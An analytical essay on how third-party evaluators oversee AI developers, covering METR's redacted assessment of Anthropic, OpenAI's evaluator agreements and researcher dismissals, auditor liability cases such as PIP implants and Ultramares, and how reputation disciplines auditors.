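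Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators criticise redactions, within limits. Under Anthropic's terms, quoted in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Apollo may explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permission "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Readers still can't see the redacted evidence, but these rights make it harder for a company to remove it quietly.

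### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can learn a lot inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. If AI helps build better AI, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check it.

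Over 11 weeks, METR held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal figures on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

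Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

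The 95% confidence interval for that estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

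Inside access made a difference to this analysis. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its usual pace. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the released ones.

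The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them work about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if AI lets a researcher set up an experiment in an afternoon, the experiment can still wait weeks for a training run or lead nowhere.

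### The evidence Anthropic removed

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 runs from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's conclusion rests on more than benchmarks, but readers can't see most of the other evidence. Anthropic redacted important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed. The details of bottlenecks may be the most serious loss, because they would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue.

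Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's policy on scaling its models safely, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since a report on the dangers of rapid progress would partly defeat its purpose if it helped competitors speed up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

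The redactions matter most to readers who suspect that METR's donors or friendships influence it, because they cannot check its verdict. Even readers who are sure of METR's honesty have reason to want the data, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own team was not unanimous. Other experts might have interpreted it differently.

Redaction can also weaken an evaluator's reason to be careful. If outsiders can't redo an analysis, they are less likely to expose a false clearance (a lower q in the decision model). When false alarms carry no penalty, halving q doubles the threshold for speaking up, so an evaluator that would have flagged a system when 30% sure would wait until it was 60% sure. METR does not seem to have become more timid in this case, since it published a less comfortable conclusion than Anthropic's. But readers know this only because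 METR was free to state its main conclusions.

A second reader with access to the full text could restore some of the scrutiny lost to redaction without helping competitors. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants the US Congress to see the complete version. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. The terms it announced in October for METR's embedded team limit redactions to predefined categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic itself decides whether something falls within a category. It is unclear how much of the missing evidence these terms would have kept in the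 assessment.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Much of the value of being inside a company comes from talking to its staff, because evaluators can rarely work out from documents alone which ones to ask for next. Those conversations can be risky for the staff. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust".

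The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

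Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the investigation and the messages behind it. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to tell an evaluator about a real danger. Whoever is right, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs, and is unsure what they did wrong, has good reason to answer an evaluator's questions briefly and volunteer nothing.

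OpenAI signed its agreements with the four assessors about five weeks later. Under Apollo's rule on conversations, an employee's remark can point Apollo towards a problem, but Apollo can't publish the information on that basis alone. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and some may talk more freely if they know their words won't go straight into a report. But to get a remark confirmed, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI roughly what was said. If only a few people knew the fact, the request could expose whoever mentioned it. Apollo can avoid this by finding the same fact in records, but only if its agreed scope includes those records.

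Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, but this doesn't specify exactly what employees can safely say. A written promise not to punish employees for answering an embedded evaluator in good faith would be clearer, and a company could still punish people who leaked the same information elsewhere.

### What a company can still take back

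The Evaluator Forum's letter sets out minimum conditions for embedding evaluators in AI companies. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. All signed in a personal capacity, but some work for METR and Transluce, so evaluators were partly stating the terms they wanted for themselves.

The letter recommends that evaluators have the same access senior employees would have for a comparable risk assessment. Anthropic's terms for METR roughly meet that condition, but OpenAI's scoped agreements do not. Both companies work with several evaluators, as the letter also recommends, but OpenAI gave each evaluator its own focus, so there may be only one outside opinion on many questions.

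The letter would allow redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. But a company could describe most of its training methods as critical intellectual property, and much of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment might qualify. The limit would be stricter if someone other than the company decided what counted as critical.

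Another of the letter's conditions is that evaluators can speak to a company's board promptly and without a filter. Directors could then read evidence that the public can't, and they have the power to act on it. But they have a duty to the company, so they are a better audience for a warning about an accident that would hurt Anthropic than for one about harm mostly to outsiders.

Protection against retaliation is the condition furthest from current practice. The letter asks companies to protect evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, including from lawsuits and loss of funding. METR acknowledged in its assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it evidently does not feel fully protected. The condition covers only evaluators, so it would not have helped the three researchers at OpenAI, although the letter separately asks for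 candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

A company can withdraw from part of an evaluation without ending the whole arrangement. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers know this because METR disclosed it, but they still don't know how Anthropic divides its computing power. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but an evaluator with a legal right to the data would not have depended on the company's willingness to continue.

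Anthropic's waiver of its veto lets METR publish whatever it has already found, but does not oblige Anthropic to grant METR's next request or invite it to examine the next model. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and OpenAI could end the relationship by not renewing the pilot. In the decision model, freedom to publish does little to reduce rV, the expected loss from annoying the developer, if the developer can respond by withholding later access. Guaranteeing access for several years, whatever the evaluator reports, would reduce rV much more.

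Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to let assessors in, which is to the company's credit but is also the main weakness of the arrangement. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, ways governments could fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent. A legal right of access would prevent a developer from shutting out evaluators because it disliked their report.

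## Legal liability for a wrong clearance

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can deny the evaluator access to its next model. People hurt by a false clearance have no contract with the evaluator and nothing to withhold from it, so their main recourse is to sue for damages. In the decision model, the risk of a lawsuit raises L, the overseer's loss when someone exposes its mistake.

### What an auditor owes to strangers

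A client can sue its auditor if the auditor's careless work costs it money. But a false clearance usually helps the client, at least for a while, and a client that has deceived its auditor will rarely sue. Those with a reason to sue are mostly outside the contract, such as a bank that relied on false accounts or a patient with a faulty implant.

Courts can judge the auditor under a negligence rule or under strict liability. A negligence rule holds the auditor accountable for its process, so the auditor pays damages only if it took less care than a competent auditor would have taken. Strict liability holds the auditor accountable for the outcome, so the auditor pays for any wrong clearance, however careful it was.

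The classic American case on claims by third parties is Ultramares Corporation v. Touche, from 1931. The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. had certified a rubber importer's accounts and supplied 32 signed copies for it to show to lenders and others. The accounts showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares lent it money, relying on the accounts, and sued the accountants when the importer failed. New York's highest court ruled that a lender in this position could sue for fraud but not for ordinary negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that accountants might otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

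Cardozo worried that the damages could be out of all proportion to the job. An auditor's fee reflects the hours it works, but the claims against it depend on how many people rely on its report. A firm that charges $200,000 could owe hundreds of millions because its client showed the report to more lenders than anyone expected. A certificate for a chatbot with 100 million users would create the same problem on a larger scale.

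Later scandals have not changed the law much. After the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company with fraudulent accounts, Germany raised the limits on auditors' liability to their clients and removed the limits for gross negligence. It gave investors no new right to sue. The United States responded to the Enron fraud by creating a regulator for auditors and banning them from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audit. Langenbucher concludes that both countries relied on structural reform rather than greater liability to outsiders.

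### The argument over strict liability

The American law professor Reinier Kraakman worked out much of the theory of gatekeeper liability in the 1980s. He saw gatekeepers as a way to stop managers whom penalties don't deter, but recognised limits. Auditors have weak powers of investigation, a penalty on the firm may not worry the individual who does the work, and a frightened auditor may demand precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

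Frank Partnoy, another law professor, argued in 2001 that negligence was too weak a standard and proposed a modified form of strict liability. In Langenbucher's summary of the theory, strict liability has advantages when third parties can sue. Third parties are more willing to sue than the client is, the auditor's contract with the client can't waive their rights, and courts don't have to decide how much care would have been enough.

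Strict liability also gives an auditor a reason to go beyond standard practice. Suppose competent auditors don't normally run the $300,000 test from the earlier example. An auditor that skips it owes nothing under a negligence rule if a system later proves unsafe, but under strict liability the auditor saves money whenever the test catches a fault.

John Coffee, who has written at length on gatekeeper failures, was wary of unlimited strict liability and suggested capping damages at a multiple of the fees the client pays. If the cap were ten times the fee, an auditor paid $200,000 could lose at most $2 million on that client, a risk an insurer can price. Coffee also pointed out that accounting rules leave managers much discretion that auditors can't fully control. The auditor is therefore not always the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

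Assaf Hamdani objects that liability for false clearances can drive away honest clients. Suppose 5 of an auditor's 100 clients are hiding serious faults, the auditor can't tell which ones, and each false clearance will cost it $10 million. To cover this, it has to add $500,000 to every client's fee. An honest company pays this surcharge for other companies' fraud, and may decide that the certificate isn't worth the price. If 50 honest clients leave, the surcharge for the rest rises to $1 million, and if another 30 leave, it rises to $2.5 million. The dishonest clients have more reason to stay, because the certificate helps them sell something that buyers would otherwise reject.

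In Hamdani's analysis, strict liability could drive out honest clients, make the whole market unravel or leave it much as it was, depending on how much the certificate is worth to each client. Honest clients are also less likely to leave as auditors get better at telling them from dishonest ones, and strict liability rewards auditors for improving. But many auditors of a new technology will be bad at this, and they could lose their honest clients before they learn. They may also be unable to get insurance, since an insurer cannot price a policy when nobody can estimate the loss.

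### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The longest legal fight over a certifier's liability concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company separate from TÜV SÜD, as its notified body. Under the EU directive then in force, TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system and its implants' design documents. It approved the quality system in 1997, renewed the approval three times, and certified the design of the silicone implants in March 2004. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, TÜV Rheinland checked PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules.

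From late 2002, PIP filled implants with an unapproved industrial silicone. It knew when TÜV was coming, so before each visit it switched production back to the approved gel and hid the evidence. The French health agency discovered the substitution when it inspected PIP in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation.

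PIP went into liquidation that month, and its insurance covered only harm that occurred on French territory. The EU's Court of Justice allowed this restriction in 2020, as Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*. Many women therefore turned to TÜV for compensation. TÜV's lawyer suggested that they were making it a scapegoat because it was solvent (Euronews, 2021). Solvency was one reason. According to a Court of Justice summary, Elisabeth Schmitt, the German patient whose case reached that court, sued TÜV because PIP was insolvent.

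| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Liable |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Not liable |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to make surprise visits, but a duty to act on warning signs; national law decides on damages |
| June 2017 | Germany's highest civil court | Not liable to Schmitt |
| October 2018 | France's highest court | Overturned the 2015 ruling and ordered a new hearing |
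| February 2020 | Germany's highest civil court | Patients can't sue under TÜV's contract with PIP, but may have a claim in tort |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Liable |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | France's highest court | At fault; the appeal court in Lyon must reconsider the damages |
| January and June 2024 | France's highest court | A certifier can be liable for omitting inspections that the facts called for |

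The EU court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps. The court also held that notified bodies act to protect patients, and left each country to decide when patients could claim damages.

Schmitt then lost in Germany. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017) found that TÜV had inspected regularly and had no warning sign before December 2008, when Schmitt received the implants. Silicone implants belong to the highest risk class, but that did not count as a warning sign. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud, but TÜV had no duty to read them without a warning sign.

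The French courts found the warning sign in PIP's purchasing records. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. It had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but had not falsified its figures for the approved gel. TÜV's auditors had inspected the purchasing department, and they told criminal investigators that checking raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court, agreed that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have revealed the substitution, because staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

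Langenbucher attributes the opposite results to the EU court's decision to leave liability to national law. Differences in the evidence also mattered. Courts in both countries asked whether TÜV had a warning sign, but the French judges could use findings from the criminal investigation. In the lower courts, Schmitt's lawyers had filed a French regulator's report without analysing its contents. By the time they relied on it, the German court could no longer consider new facts.

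Under the German reading, a certifier must examine the records only after seeing a warning sign. If the warning sign is in the records, the certifier is safer not opening them. The French reading removes part of the incentive not to look by holding auditors responsible for what was visible in a department they said they had checked.

TÜV's defence had some substance. It argued that comparing gel purchases with production meant separating one material from many others and allowing for stocks and cancelled orders. It also said that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than its competitors' until late 2009. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. An auditor can be both a victim of fraud and careless. But judges, like the senior auditors who rated Sam, know the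 outcome, so an anomaly may look more obvious to them than it did in 2004.

The two countries' positions have since moved closer together. In 2020 a German health insurer sought about €50,000 for operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020) rejected a claim based on the certification contract, because PIP had signed it to gain access to the market and not to protect patients. But it held that German medical device law exists partly to protect patients, so a tort claim was possible, and sent the case back to a lower court. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that two French rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier can be liable.

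The damages came late and varied widely. After the 2015 ruling, hundreds of women had to repay money they had received (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)). In 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety. It rejected claims from another 6,205, who could not show that they had received the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021)). Two years later the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)).

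If all 13,456 women received that average, TÜV would owe about €223 million. Gen Re, a reinsurer, estimated that there were more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide, who would be owed €6.6 billion at the same average. Cardozo was worried about sums like these. But the first appeal court ruling that TÜV was liable came more than 16 years after the November 2004 audit, at which TÜV should have noticed the missing purchases. The auditors who visited PIP that year had little reason to expect such a bill. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers, which affects auditors' work immediately, regardless of how a court later rules.

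### Whether liability changes what auditors do

Some Chinese audit firms were once partnerships whose partners risked their personal assets, while others were companies with limited liability. Firth, Mo and Wong (2012), in *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism*, found that auditors with unlimited liability were more likely to issue modified opinions, which express a reservation about a client's accounts. The decision model predicts this when L rises.

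British audit firms reduced their partners' liability by converting from ordinary partnerships to limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal assets. In *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets from the threat of liability*, Lennox and Li (2012) found no evidence that audits became worse after the change. A decline would be expected if fear of losing their homes had kept partners careful.

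Rating agencies reacted badly to greater legal risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for American investors to bring fraud claims against the agencies and increased supervision by the securities regulator. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that the agencies then gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for borrowers that did not default. Markets also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that downgrades had become less informative.

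These results conflict less than they seem to. The Chinese study mainly measured how readily auditors objected. More reservations could mean auditors found more faults, or that they reported weaker suspicions to protect themselves. The study of rating agencies examined false alarms directly and found more of them, as the decision model predicts when L rises and false alarms carry no penalty. In the earlier example, doubling the penalty for a false clearance lowers the firm's threshold from 10% to 5%, so the firm would flag systems it thinks are 94% likely to be safe.

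The British partners also had less at stake in the change than it might seem, because their firms could still lose capital, clients and reputation. Putting partners' homes at risk as well may add little deterrence. Personal liability might have added more in China, where lawsuits against auditors were rarer and legal institutions weaker. However, firms in both countries had some choice over their legal form, and more cautious auditors may have chosen differently from less cautious ones.

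Dodd-Frank applied to every rating agency at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The economy was also recovering, and when fewer borrowers default, more of the earlier warnings turn out to be false. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang tested for this and concluded that the business cycle did not explain their results. They attribute the change largely to the agencies' concern for their reputations, because the change was strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more reputation to protect. Langenbucher notes that the new legal exposure was limited in practice, so a law can evidently make overseers more timid even if few of them ever pay damages.

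### Why AI certifiers are a hard case

Langenbucher argues that the usual objections to strict liability apply more strongly to AI. An accountant and a client both know what a "going concern" is, whereas researchers still dispute what makes a model "fair" or "explainable". Many AI audits also involve predictions, and the benchmark for judging them may not exist until afterwards. These uncertainties make lawsuits unpredictable and insurance expensive, and encourage auditors to recommend more precautions than a system needs. The public may also read a certificate as approval of the whole product when the auditor examined only bias or documentation. An auditor with such narrow access is rarely the party that could prevent an accident most cheaply.

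Unsettled standards are a problem for negligence too, since a court can't tell whether an auditor took too little care without some idea of how much was enough. Strict liability avoids that difficulty but requires the court to decide whether the clearance was wrong. A laboratory could settle this for PIP's gel, but experts might never agree on whether a hiring tool was fair, or whether a model's risk was "low" when no disaster occurred. Strict liability might therefore suit narrow claims, such as that a safeguard blocks the attacks on a published list. Even then, Langenbucher's point about narrow access would be a reason to cap the damages.

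European law puts most of the liability on developers. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. People can claim for injury, damage to property or lost data, and courts may presume that a product was defective if the defect would be excessively difficult to prove. The directive does not cover certifiers, because they don't make the product. A separate proposal on liability for AI would not have covered them either, and the European Commission withdrew it in October 2025. The AI Act requires certifiers, which it calls notified bodies, to carry insurance, but Langenbucher thinks this is more likely to cover claims by developers than by injured people.

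An injured person who can collect from a solvent developer has little need to sue the certifier. The certifier's liability matters most when the developer has gone bankrupt, as PIP had, or when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Under the directive, good documentation helps a developer rebut the presumption of a defect, so its lawyers may prefer an auditor that produces orderly records to one that searches for problems. Shielding certified developers from liability would strengthen that preference.

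Suing an evaluator accomplishes little if it can't pay the damages. Suppose a nonprofit evaluator has $5 million and a 2% chance of exposure after a false clearance. Its expected loss is at most $100,000, whether the harm is $20 million or $20 billion. If annoying the developer would cost it an expected $40,000, it has a financial reason to speak up only when it sees more than a 40% chance that a clearance would be false. For a firm that could pay $20 million, the threshold would be 10%. Larger awards would mostly affect big accounting firms, which have money to lose and other business to turn to. Those firms might then leave more of the work to evaluators that can't pay. An evaluator that promises no assurance, such as METR, would also be harder to sue, because injured people would struggle to show that it owed them a duty of care.

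### When the developer sues the evaluator

An evaluator can also get into legal trouble for testing or criticising a system. The best-known examples come from social media. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers, saying the project broke its rules on collecting data. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical research on hate speech on the platform, and sought damages for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the nonprofit for its speech, and X appealed. Even a defendant that wins has to pay for lawyers and spend months on the case.

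Outsiders who test AI models without an invitation face similar risks. Testing a safeguard means trying to break it, which developers' terms of service often forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues ask developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal through an independent process, so that the developer would not be the only judge of good faith.

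A developer gives up little by promising not to sue, and researchers who already have employee-level access hardly need the promise. It would matter most to academics and small organisations that no developer has invited, and they have the least reason to protect a relationship with one. But the developer can withdraw a voluntary promise. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law on hacking. That policy does not prevent a company from suing, and it was written with software vulnerabilities in mind, so its protection for tests of bias or harmful advice is less certain.

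The threat of a lawsuit can stop an evaluator from flagging a problem it would otherwise have reported. Suppose the firm with a threshold of 10% faces a 5% chance that the developer will sue over a critical report, and that defending the suit would cost $4 million even if the report is right. This adds $200,000 to the expected cost of flagging and raises the threshold to 60%. To bring it back to 10% through penalties alone, the firm's expected loss from a false clearance would have to be six times as large. Removing the threat of a lawsuit is much cheaper and doesn't drive away honest clients.

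The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody answers for careless work. If they cover only auditors that follow best practice, they may not protect an auditor that tries a new kind of attack, even though that attack may be the one that finds the fault. A safe harbour could instead bar developers from suing over honest tests and critical findings, while leaving injured people free to sue an auditor that carelessly cleared an unsafe system.

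## Reputation and track records

An overseer that nobody can successfully sue may still lose business when people find out it was wrong. The standard argument is that this keeps auditors honest, because one client's fee is worth less to them than the trust of all their other clients. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, calls auditors and similar professionals "reputational intermediaries", who stake their reputations on information that investors can't easily check.

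If the argument is right, Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had a strong incentive to protect its reputation. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds* reports that Enron paid Andersen $52 million for auditing and consulting in 2000, while Andersen's total revenue was about $9 billion a year. Enron therefore brought in about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue. If objecting to false accounts would certainly have lost it this client, and exposure would have lost it all its business, then under the decision model Andersen should have objected whenever it saw more than a 0.6% chance of exposure. Yet it approved accounts that overstated Enron's earnings by $586 million over nearly five years, though it said Enron had misled its accountants.

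One explanation is that Andersen had kept most of its business after earlier failures. In 2001 it paid a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management, and it had agreed to pay $110 million to settle a lawsuit over another client, Sunbeam, but it was still the world's fifth-largest accounting firm. Another is that the people deciding how to treat Enron worked in Andersen's Houston office, and Enron's fees of a million dollars a week mattered much more to that office than to the firm as a whole.

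### What has to go right

Reputation gives an overseer a reason to be accurate only if people discover its errors and trace them to the overseer, and it then loses business from people who want accuracy rather than leniency. In the decision model, discovery and tracing determine q, and the loss of business determines L. If people discover one error in five and trace half of those to the overseer, q is 10%.

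Errors in financial audits often surface when a company runs out of money. But a hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants can do so unnoticed for years unless someone rechecks the audit.

Responsibility can be hard to trace even after a scandal becomes public. KPMG's American firm obtained leaked information about which of its audits the regulator planned to inspect, and did not name the partners involved. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* finds that KPMG's overall reputation did not suffer, but investors lowered their valuations of clients whose audit partner had changed, because they couldn't tell whether KPMG had dismissed the partner or the partner had rotated off on schedule. *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, did find signs that more clients left after the news broke, so the scandal may have hurt the firm somewhat. Responsibility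 for an AI accident could be even harder to trace, since the developer, its customer and several evaluators who each checked different things could all blame one another.

Garages and rating agencies failed the third condition because their paying customers preferred leniency. An AI evaluator's reputation for accuracy is worth most if governments, insurers or business customers refuse to rely on evaluators without one.

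### Two firms that lost clients

The best evidence that reputation matters comes from Germany and Japan, where investors could rarely recover much from auditors. Clients there had much less reason to leave a disgraced auditor just to find one with enough money left to pay damages, as clients in the United States may do.

KPMG audited ComROAD, a small German maker of navigation systems. Accountancy Age's *KPMG dragged into German fraud* (2002) reported that a Hong Kong business that apparently did not exist accounted for between 63% and 97% of ComROAD's revenue from 1998 to 2000. KPMG withdrew its opinions on all three years' accounts and resigned. ComROAD later lowered its 2001 revenue figure from €93.6 million to €1.3 million, according to DW's *Comroad Scales Down Figures After Boss’s Conviction* (2002).

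Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that shares in KPMG's other clients fell by 3% around events in the ComROAD scandal, after adjusting for market movements. The fall was larger for companies that probably needed a good audit more. More clients than usual also left KPMG that year, mostly small companies that, like ComROAD, had recently gone public. But these were also the clients KPMG had most reason to drop, and the study can't show which side ended the relationship.

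Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) raise that objection in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, a study of a larger scandal in Japan. Kanebo, a cosmetics company audited by PwC's Japanese affiliate, ChuoAoyama, had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Starting in July 2005, prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices and indicted three of its auditors, who later admitted their part in the fraud. Even so, the firm had 469 listed clients in the fiscal year that ended in March 2006, only two fewer than the year before.

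In May 2006 the Japanese regulator suspended ChuoAoyama for two months, although the financial community had expected a modest fine. The number of its listed clients then dropped to 362, including 52 that moved to a smaller firm PwC had set up to offer better audits. ChuoAoyama's client turnover for the year was 23.7%, compared with about 1% in most years at the other large firms. Larger companies and those with more room to grow were the most likely to leave. None of the clients that left just after the suspension had the same audit partner sign its accounts at the new firm, which suggests that they wanted different auditors.

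Reputation clearly mattered here, but much of the effect came from the regulator. By suspending the firm, it showed clients that the problem went beyond three auditors and made them look for a temporary replacement, which removed much of the usual burden of switching. About three-quarters of the clients stayed anyway. Departures stopped once the suspension ended, and PwC closed the firm only after irregularities emerged at another client, Nikko Cordial, in December 2006. PwC's conduct may be better evidence for the theory, since it gave up a large business in Japan to protect its name elsewhere.

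Chinese companies have been more forgiving of penalised auditors. Zhang, Luo and Gao found in *Staying or switching* that 89% of listed clients kept their audit firm after the securities regulator penalised it between 2008 and 2023. Companies that needed to raise money were more likely to switch, presumably because they had to convince investors. Those with close ties to their auditors tended to stay, and accounting quality fell at the companies that did. Even a public, traceable penalty does little if most clients care more about low fees and a familiar auditor.

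### Arthur Andersen's collapse

Andersen eventually lost all its business, but too late to help Enron's investors. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen admitted in January 2002 that its staff had shredded documents about the company. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002) describes a study of 284 of Andersen's clients, whose market value fell by 2% in the three days after the admission. Clients of the Houston office that had audited Enron fell by 4%. Skinner and Srinivasan note that other researchers dispute the link to Andersen's reputation, because unrelated news came out on the same dates.

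Most clients waited even longer to leave. *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (Barton, 2005) found that about 95% of the clients sampled did not switch until after prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002. By then those clients had reason to doubt that the firm would survive, whatever they thought of its audits. An executive at one client, Swift Energy, had compared the danger to a run on a bank, in which customers leave because they expect others to leave.

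A run on an audit firm punishes it heavily but imprecisely. Andersen had 28,000 employees in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005, only about 200 remained. The threat of such a collapse might deter a firm's leaders, but an auditor who has seen several scandals end in affordable settlements has little reason to expect one.

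### Why a clean record proves little

Severe AI accidents pose a further problem, because they should be rare even among systems that an evaluator ought to have stopped. Suppose a careful evaluator clears ten systems that each carry a 1% chance of disaster, and a careless one clears ten that each carry a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chances that each evaluator sees no disaster are:

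careful: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

careless: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If each system a careful evaluator clears has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and each system a careless one clears has a 5% chance, both evaluators will probably have perfect records after ten clearances. Someone who initially thought an evaluator equally likely to be careful or careless should then be only 60% confident that one with a perfect record is careful. Reaching 95% confidence would take 72 clearances without a disaster. At six systems a year, that is 12 years, during which both the systems and the evaluator's staff would change a great deal. If the risks were 0.1% and 0.5%, it would take more than 700 clearances.

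People learn more about an evaluator from disasters, but disasters do harm and can be misleading. About one in ten careful evaluators would have at least one disaster among ten systems they cleared, and might lose their reputation through bad luck. The calculation also assumes that people know roughly how dangerous the systems were to begin with, and can adjust for evaluators that choose harmless ones.

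### Building a record from smaller predictions

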